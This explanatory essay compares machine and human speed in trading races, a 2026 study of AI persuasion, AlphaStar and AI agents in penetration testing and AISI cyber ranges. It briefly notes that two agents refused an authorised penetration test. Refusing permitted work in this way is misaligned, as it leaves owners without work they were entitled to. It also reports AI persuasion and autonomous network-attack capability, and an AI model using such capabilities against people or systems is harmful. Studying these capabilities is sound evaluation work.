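Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up, and falling by more than 0.8 per cent. A spike was the same pattern in the opposite direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, more than ten a day.

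The prices usually recovered at once. Cartlidge and Cliff argue that news can't account for this, because two equally weighty and opposite pieces of news would have to arrive in quick succession, thousands of times. Johnson and colleagues conclude that below a certain duration the market behaves differently and only machines take part. In an earlier version of their paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they describe frequent crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds.

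The jumps may have a simpler cause than the crowds of competing algorithms that the researchers propose. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events across different years and found that liquidity, the quantity of shares that traders are offering to buy or sell near the current price, plays the dominant role. If few sell offers are waiting in the order book, one large purchase can use up ten of them in a row and push the price up ten ticks without any competition between algorithms. Whatever the cause, nobody can step in before the price recovers.

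Cartlidge and Cliff tried to reproduce the machine-only market in the laboratory by varying how long the programs paused between actions. When the programs were faster than any person, a smaller share of trades took place between people and programs. Cartlidge and Cliff treat this as indirect evidence for what Johnson and colleagues found, because the laboratory market was too small and restricted to produce sudden price jumps.

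### Races in London shares

An exchange's usual records cover completed trades and standing orders, so they show who won a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses message data, which also include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. According to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, the data contain 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange. They cover every share in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

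They found about one race a minute in each of the hundred largest shares, or about 500 a day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

A typical race is worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They estimate that the races add half a basis point to everyone's trading costs, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Few private investors would notice this cost, which they pay because other traders have faster computers.

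### Nerves and decisions

The reaction times in the table are approximate, and the one for eight buttons is based on a rate of about 5 bits per second, which psychologists measured with lamps and keys.

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Most common London race | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Nerve signal travelling one metre | 8 thousandths of a second |
| Language model writing one word, at 60 words a second | 17 thousandths |
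| Person pressing a button when a light comes on | 0.2 seconds |
| Person choosing the right one of eight buttons | 0.6 seconds |
| Person reading a ten-word headline | 2.6 seconds |

A trading race can last ten millionths of a second, during which a signal in the fastest human nerve travels 1.2 millimetres. A person who expects the news and has a finger on the button is still about 0.2 seconds late, which is 20,000 times the length of the race. Training and intelligence make no difference, because the delay lies in the eye, the brain's basic processing and the muscles. Even light travels only three kilometres during the race, so trading firms pay to place their machines next to the exchange's.

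Language models would lose these races too. At 60 words a second, a model takes more than 1,600 times as long as a race lasts to write a single word. The winning systems are specialised programs that do very little calculation per message.

Cartlidge and Cliff say people are missing from these short timescales because they react too slowly, not because they process information too slowly. That is right for the London races, but less so for the longer jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted. Within a second and a half, someone could press a button but couldn't also read a headline, work out whether the fall was an error and choose a response. They could act in time only if they had decided beforehand.

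### Slowing the market

People therefore moved to decisions they can make in advance. They choose what a program trades, how much it may lose and when it should stop, and they write or approve the rules it follows. In a 2006 report, *The Trader is Dead, Long Live The Trader!*, IBM's consultants predicted that once software could carry out trades faster and more cheaply, paying people to do so would soon make little sense.

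A limit set in advance doesn't help much if it is wrong, or if many firms' programs react to one another in ways nobody foresaw. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 7 per cent in five minutes and then regained most of the loss over the next twenty. During this "flash crash", shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded for one cent.

One remedy is to pause trading briefly. During the 2010 crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed, though a single case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. American regulators later introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that move too far too quickly. Those rules don't cover other markets, such as currencies. In October 2016 the pound fell 6 per cent against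 other currencies in two minutes before recovering most of the loss.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to orders. The American exchange IEX, for instance, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second so that it can update some of its prices before a faster trader can exploit them. But a human reaction takes nearly 600 times as long. The delay protects slower machines from faster ones, and a person benefits only if it protects her order.

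In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price. Arriving first within the interval no longer helps, so traders who want the out-of-date ask at £10.02 have to outbid one another. The bidding pushes the price towards £10.10, and the slow seller loses less, even though she still can't cancel in time.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that removed latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, though they calculated this from the London data rather than measuring it in a trial. In the laboratory, Cartlidge and Cliff similarly found that faster programs could make the whole market less efficient. Wah, Hurd and Wellman note in *Strategic Market Choice* that batch markets have to attract traders, and that it is unclear how they would come into wide use while continuous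 markets remain open. Traders who profit from speed have a reason to stay in continuous markets.

Slowing the environment to human pace is an alternative to augmenting people, but it requires someone with authority over everybody who competes there. An exchange can delay every order, for example, whereas a law firm can't slow down its rivals' software, and its clients would probably not want it to.

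Slowing the market would not necessarily make people equal to the machines. The IBM and Bristol programs beat people even while waiting one to five seconds to act. To compete equally, people would need a market much slower than that, or programs of their own.

### Profit without knowing the price

The programs needed very little knowledge to win. The experimenters set every limit price for a fictitious commodity, so neither side had to judge what it was worth and both only had to haggle. In 1993 the economists Gode and Sunder tested programs that named random prices, subject only to the rule that they must not trade at a loss. These markets came almost as close to full efficiency as markets of people did, because the auction itself produced most of the efficiency. Cliff later showed that the result depended on the particular supply and demand that Gode and Sunder had chosen, and that random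 traders failed in other ordinary markets. His program ZIP fixed this with only a small addition.

The programs did not win on speed alone, because GDX did much better than ZIP on the same timer. GDX gained by calculating odds consistently and planning several trades ahead, which people find hard to do every second for half an hour. It was better at bargaining, but it had no knowledge of companies, since the market didn't involve any.

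Real markets need someone to work out what a share is worth, but a trader can profit without doing that work. The winner of a contest at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s was Kaplan's Sniper, a program that waits silently until the best bid and best ask are close together, or until the market is about to close, and then takes the deal if it is profitable. It beat more elaborate programs that used statistical forecasts and machine learning. But in a market made up only of Snipers, nobody trades until the last moment, and the prices are no guide to value. The machine that buys at £10.02 has the same weakness, because its profit depends on someone, possibly another program, having worked out that the share is worth £10.10.

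## Text persuasion with the machine slowed to human speed

The IBM programs haggled over a commodity that nobody needed to know anything about, but someone who argues for a higher pension age needs facts and has to answer objections. The audience also reads at human speed, so replying a few millionths of a second sooner doesn't help. Good human persuaders might therefore hold their own against a machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting any data. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment they slowed the AI to a human pace to find out where its advantage came from.

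### How the researchers measured persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, each person answered three questions about a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

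A web application then paired the person at random with a human or an AI, who argued for the policy in a text chat. The two sides took turns for two to ten rounds, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards they answered the same three questions.

Some participants chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject instead. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference from this control group, adjusting for each person's first score and the policy. An effect of 8 points would move someone from 40 to 48 if she would have stayed at 40 after the neutral chat.

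The AI side consisted of six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, that study covered 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that models that used more facts persuaded more people, while tailoring arguments to the individual did little.

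### The people who argued against the AI

The researchers began with 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find better persuaders, they ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, then invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI.

They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, and the group had been competing for almost nine years on average. The debaters chose the ten policies by vote, so they argued positions they expected to argue well. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

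They had good financial reason to try. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned an average bonus of between £8 and £10 per conversation, with more for doing better relative to the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
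| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | the above and about 8 more paid hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people's views by about 13 points, a little over one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

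An average can hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to identify. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

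Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result. People often held several conversations in a row, and they were no less persuasive at the end than at the start. Fatigue may still matter over a full working week.

### Coaching the debaters

Most of the debaters came back for the second experiment, in which the researchers let them study the AI that had beaten them. They practised against it and read its instructions over two four-hour sessions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

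Coached participants argued more like the AI. Their messages grew by about ten words, or 19 per cent, and they made 54 per cent more claims that a fact-checker could verify. But their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

### Slowing the AI down

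In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to arrive in less than a second. To test whether this difference produced the AI's lead, the researchers slowed and shortened the AI's replies in some conversations. They delayed each reply by around 92 seconds, varying the wait from message to message, and aimed for an average length of 51 words.

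Getting the length right took some arithmetic, because models follow instructions about length only loosely. Each day the researchers calculated a new target from the messages they had already collected:

ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average length so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and a model is averaging 60 after 40 per cent of the conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51 if the model complies.

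Slowing the AI to human speed erased its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6, which leaves room for a small advantage on either side but rules out the 4-point lead the AI had at full speed. People talked with the slowed AI for about as many rounds as with the fast one (6.4 against 6.5), so the lead didn't disappear because they gave up waiting.

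The slowed AI was still persuasive. If it matched the coached debaters, it moved people by nearly 10 points, about twice the effect of the ordinary workers and 2 or 3 points more than the tournament winners. These comparisons are approximate because they use results from different experiments. They suggest that speed and length account for the AI's lead over champions who had prepared for weeks, but that most people would be less persuasive than even an AI that wrote as slowly as they did.

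### Composing at 34 words a minute

The debaters' replies also make it possible to measure how fast skilled people compose an argument, as distinct from copying one:

54 words ÷ 95 seconds × 60 ≈ 34 words a minute

By the formula that gave an expert copy typist 10 bits a second, the debaters produced

54 words × 5 characters × 1 bit ÷ 95 seconds ≈ 2.8 bits a second

The debaters were slower than the average volunteer in the Finnish typing study, who typed 51 words a minute, although few people are likely to be better at arguing quickly. The 95 seconds seem to include reading the other person's message and deciding how to answer it. Someone who types 51 words a minute needs about 64 seconds for 54 words, which leaves 31 seconds for reading and thinking. An expert who types 120 words a minute would need 27 seconds and have 68 left. The researchers didn't publish the debaters' typing speeds,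 so this division of the time is a guess, but typing and thinking probably each took a substantial part of it.

Under either explanation, the debaters had little room to improve. To write 294 words in 95 seconds, a debater would have to type 186 words a minute without stopping to think, which is about one and a half times as fast as the expert typist. Coaching may have helped so little because it could teach the debaters to use more facts but not to write five times as much.

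Although the other person also reads slowly, the AI gained by filling time that a human opponent had to leave empty. At 233 words a minute, a reader needs about 76 seconds for the AI's 294 words and 14 seconds for a debater's 54. Someone talking to a debater therefore waits for a minute and a half before reading, while someone talking to the AI spends most of that time reading. The AI couldn't have gained much more this way, because a much longer message would have taken longer to read than the debater's whole turn.

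### What the cap changed at the same time

The slowed condition changed both the length and the speed of the AI's messages, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Two more conditions would separate them, one with long messages sent after a long wait and one with short messages sent at once. The participants' ratings hint that the loss of content mattered more than annoyance at the wait. When the researchers slowed the AI, its scores for strength of argument and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by only 6 or 7, and people found it more human.

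Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims that could be fact-checked. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness across all the human and AI groups. After adjusting for it, they found no reliable difference between people and AI. The AI's lead was also smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), as one would expect if the AI persuaded people by informing them.

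This evidence is weaker than the figure of 89 per cent suggests. It comes from a comparison of group averages, and the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. The slowed condition also fits the theory badly. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims was a rise of 54 per cent, so they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Additional claims may have diminishing returns, or the debaters may have had another advantage, such as a better sense of which fact would matter to the person they were talking to. The claims also did not have to be true to count. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

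The cap did not reduce the AI's stored knowledge, so a slowed model can still recall a statistic on any of the ten policies without looking anything up. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, an article by Techdirt, credits the AI's success to the range of its knowledge and the speed at which it could present it, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. The tie shows only that the slowed AI's knowledge was not enough to beat people who had chosen the subjects and researched them for weeks. The slowed AI might well have won on a subject announced five minutes beforehand.

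Some of the debaters' slowness came from the experiment itself. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. Human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner can paste in a prepared answer of three hundred words. Prepared text would have removed much of the delay caused by the interface, though debaters would still have had to find the right passage and adapt it.

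The result also depends on the medium. At an ordinary speaking rate of 160 words a minute, a debater could say about 250 words in the 95 seconds she took to type a reply. An AI that talks can't go much faster than its listener can follow, so most of its speed advantage would disappear in spoken conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues don't assume that people would then do better, citing recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which sympathetic listening added nothing to the effect of a video call.

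An older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, did about as well as people when outsiders judged the debates. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 six-turn written debates between the model and 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2 per cent of the debates and came sixth of the 21 contestants. The two results don't conflict, because judging who argued better is different from measuring whether a participant's own opinion moved.

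### Donations, and whether the effect lasts

Changing a questionnaire answer costs participants nothing, so in the fourth experiment the researchers measured donations instead. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it the participant donated to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

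The AI raised 14.7 pence more per participant than the canvassers and was more than three times as effective. An earlier version of the paper also showed a clear lead, of 10.8 pence, with the AI 17.2 pence above the control group and the canvassers 6.4 pence above it. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, although the instructions had mentioned only one of them. The researchers didn't run a slowed version of this experiment, so they can't say whether the AI's fundraising lead came from speed and length.

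Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that giving away fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 each. Linch places AI's general persuasive ability, including advertising and building relationships, somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional, because its visible effects seem too small for a higher ranking. Linch also describes the second experiment as adding advantages for the people and handicaps for the AI until the two performed equally well. That description is fair, and the experiment was useful because it showed which handicap removed the lead. Outside a laboratory, nobody will make the AI wait 92 seconds, so it would not have that handicap.

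The researchers asked participants the same questions again in September 2026. Within months, the effects had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had also paid people to sit through a conversation. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and writing faster doesn't obviously help an AI get that attention. The persuaders were strangers to the participants. A friend or family doctor may do better, and so may politicians, negotiators and salespeople, whom nobody tested.

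### AlphaStar and the argument over fair limits

Several years earlier, researchers had tried limiting a machine to human conditions in the computer game StarCraft II. Two players collect resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Speed matters a lot because a player may have to direct hundreds of units. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played under three sets of conditions, and the arguments over them show how hard it is to decide when a machine has been slowed enough.

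In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the system averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa. It took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it saw, which is slower than a person pressing a button when a light comes on. On these figures it had no advantage in speed.

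Average action rates can hide short bursts of speed, however, and a battle may last only a few seconds. Five days after its announcement, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. It also conceded that the program's actions might be more precise than a person's, an advantage that a limit on the number of clicks would not remove.

AlphaStar had also received a list of the units in view across the whole map, with their properties, while a human player has to move a camera and choose where to look. DeepMind therefore trained another version that had to move the camera, and it was almost as strong as the first on the company's internal ranking. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or a wider view. But in the only public test of that claim, an exhibition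 match, MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and one game is little evidence either way.

Later in 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, described a version that had to use the game's camera and could make only about 22 actions in any five seconds. The researchers limited it because the game's designers had human limits in mind, and "removing those constraints changes the nature of the game". It played anonymously on the official online server, ranked above 99.8 per cent of the players there, and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three races.

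Boing Boing's *AI plays StarCraft II at "Grandmaster" level* (2019) quotes DeepMind's statement that it had tightened the limits in collaboration with TLO. TLO, the professional who approved the conditions, also co-wrote the paper, so he was not an outside judge. A writer for the games site Rock Paper Shotgun found the result impressive "but worth scrutinising", and noted that AlphaStar couldn't beat the very best players. It ranked in the top 0.15 per cent of about 90,000 players on the European server, a bracket of roughly 135. Vinyals and colleagues add that anonymous games don't show how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

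They also varied the limit on actions, in a simplified set-up with one map and one pairing of races. Versions with a lower limit played worse, and so did versions with a higher limit or none, possibly because they spent their training perfecting small skirmishes instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

AlphaStar trained under its limits, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues took models trained without any and told them to be brief. They also kept the instruction to persuade by providing information, which had worked for models that could write at any length. A model trained to argue in fifty words might choose its facts more carefully and beat the coached debaters at their own pace. The tie is therefore good evidence of what the AI models of 2025 and 2026 lost when slowed, but weaker evidence that a slow machine can do no better than a well-prepared person.

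## Security testers and software agents on the same network

In the persuasion experiments, the AI was limited by how fast one person could read. Work on a large computer network doesn't have this limit, because the network contains thousands of machines and several testers can examine different ones at once. Organisations pay professionals to look for weaknesses in their networks before criminals find them, which is called penetration testing. The owner gives permission, lists the machines the testers may touch, and receives a report. Most tests take one or two weeks. Testers use programs that scan many machines automatically, but they decide for themselves which results to examine more closely.

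Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared AI agents with ten cybersecurity professionals on a live network of about 8,000 machines in the computer science department of a large research university. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. Four of the ten had previously discovered serious flaws in software with at least 500,000 users.

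The researchers tested six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate checker tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other rotated among five supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time.

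### How the scoring worked

The researchers gave each valid finding points for how hard the weakness was to detect (*D*), how hard it was to exploit (*E*) and how much damage it could do (*W*). *D* and *E* run from 1 to 10, and *W* from 1 for a minor matter to 8 for a critical one. A tester who demonstrated what an intruder could do with the weakness scored

*D* + *E* + *W*

and a tester who only confirmed that it existed scored

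*D* − 0.2*E* + *W*

For example, a manufacturer's default password left on a server is a critical weakness that is easy to find and exploit, so *D* and *E* are both 3. It scores 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points with a demonstration and 3 − 0.6 + 8 = 10.4 without one.

| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
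| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 16 | 15 | 39.0 to 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 7 | 6 | 25.4 and 26.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

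The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled early on.

ARTEMIS's second place is less certain than it looks. Lin and colleagues report a total of 85.8 points for the fourth-placed professional, but the individual findings they list add up to 93.8, apparently because the total omits one critical weakness. With it included, ARTEMIS is still second, but by only 1.4 points. The same professional also found the most serious set of weaknesses but demonstrated few of them, and so would have come first under a scoring scheme that ignored difficulty.

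GPT-5's results depended heavily on the harness. It beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in CyAgent. ARTEMIS helped by keeping the model organised over a long job. It didn't add security knowledge, since GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent on a standard set of short exercises.

### False reports and the hourly rate

The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case the server returned a code that normally means success, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

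The version that came second beat nine professionals and cost $59 an hour to run, about as much as an American penetration tester, who earns $125,034 a year on average, or about $60 an hour. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but beat only half of the professionals. Jones (2025) wrote in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, which announced the study on the website of the security company Gray Swan, that purpose-built agents could outperform most professionals "at a fraction of the cost", but neither version did both.

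Cost per valid finding is a better measure of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, so ten hours at $60 an hour comes to $87 a finding. If ARTEMIS spent evenly over its 16 hours, the more expensive version cost about $66 a finding and the cheaper one about $30. The ARTEMIS figures leave out the researcher who watched the agents and the time spent rejecting false reports, and the figure for the professionals leaves out what an employer pays on top of wages.

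### Ten agents and one list of machines

A tester with ten hours to cover 8,000 machines has four and a half seconds for each, so everyone relied on scanning programs for the first pass. The main difference between people and ARTEMIS was how they followed up on the results. Whenever a scan found something promising, ARTEMIS started a sub-agent to investigate it and continued down the list. The third-placed professional noticed a server worth investigating later but never went back to it, although other people reported a weakness there.

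A made-up example shows how much time the extra agents can save. Suppose a tester has 200 machines to check and each takes her 12 minutes, which makes 40 hours. Another 10 hours of the job have to happen in sequence, because she must plan the test, work out how one weakness leads to another and write the report. She needs 50 hours in all, or more than six working days. Ten agents that are no faster than she is need

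10 + 40/10 = 14 hours

When four fifths of a 50-hour job can run in parallel, ten agents finish it only 3.6 times as fast as one tester, as Amdahl's law predicts. If half of the job had to happen in sequence, the agents would need 27.5 hours and would be less than twice as fast.

ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once but averaged only 2.8. At that average, the 50-hour job would take about 24 hours. The study therefore shows modest parallel work, well below what copying allows in principle.

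Ten hired testers would also finish in 14 hours, and they would bring ten different backgrounds. The ten professionals together found 49 distinct weaknesses, while the best individual found 13. Most of the 49 were each found by only one or two people. Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to overlook the same things. The more expensive version of ARTEMIS switches its supervising model between sessions to vary its approach. Copying an agent is therefore more useful for running the same check on a long list of items than for thinking of a check that nobody has tried.

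Agents don't tire, but the study offers little evidence of how much that matters, because the professionals could spread their ten hours over four days. Tirelessness also didn't make the agents persistent. Codex reported after less than 20 minutes that it was finished, and CyAgent did so in under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. ARTEMIS kept going because its harness responded to "finished" by ending the session, summarising the notes and starting a new session.

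### What ARTEMIS missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness that gave them control of a Windows computer through its graphical screen. ARTEMIS could not operate the screen properly, and it reported two lesser faults in the same equipment before moving on. But working through text commands helped it once. Modern browsers would not load an old server's web page, and the professionals gave up on it. Both versions of ARTEMIS could still reach the server and found a critical weakness there.

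The strongest professionals tended to investigate further after a discovery, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted it and moved on. Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail to test whether it lacked the skill to find them or only the idea of where to look. With hints, it found each of the four at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore recognising where to look, which is also where the professionals' experience seems to have helped most.

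Ten hours is much less than the one or two weeks of a normal test. More time might have helped the professionals, who were still finding vulnerabilities at the end. But the winner had done a good deal of work before the official start, and ARTEMIS might otherwise have come closer to first place. Lin and colleagues say the groups were too small for meaningful statistical tests. The order could easily have been different with another ten professionals.

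The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. This helped both people and agents, so it probably distorts the ranking less than it distorts estimates of how either would do against a real defence.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The agents in that study used models from 2025, and later models are much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from a first look at the network to complete control of it. Unlike in the university test, most steps depend on earlier ones, so dividing them among copies of an agent would save little time.

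AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 in AISI's first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so a difference of one attempt means little. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

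The 20 hours is AISI's estimate, and its accuracy is uncertain. For a separate set of shorter security tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and relied on expert judgement for the rest. It has few human timings for the longest of these tasks.

In April Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a post on his personal blog, calculated that a human expert would do the 32-step job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview at the prices and success rates of the time. An agent that fails seven times in ten is indeed a poor substitute for a tester who nearly always succeeds. But nobody has to run the attempts one after another. If each has a 3 in 10 chance and they are independent, ten simultaneous attempts give

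1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

or a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Copies can help with a chain of steps in this way even though they can't divide it between them. The customer pays for all ten attempts, however, and on a defended network the failed ones might alert the security staff.

### Zero Energy

Bowley's point about reliability held only until December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early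 because of an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve the range, at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, at $429. The results compare only models, so they don't show how a person would do. But $168 buys less than three hours of an average American tester's time, and it seems unlikely that anyone could solve this range that quickly. The models were not especially fast, and 42.6 hours is longer than a person's working week. But they could work through the night, and an operator could start twelve runs on the same day.

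Several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a real company. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature for technical reasons and disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI still calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better harnesses, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. That is a fair description of the models, but they still benefited from the easier network.

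Neither range had people defending it, and The Last Ones carried no penalty for setting off alerts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that these conditions matter. Average success on simulated network attacks rose from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but success on tasks that tested evasion rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. Irregular also found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

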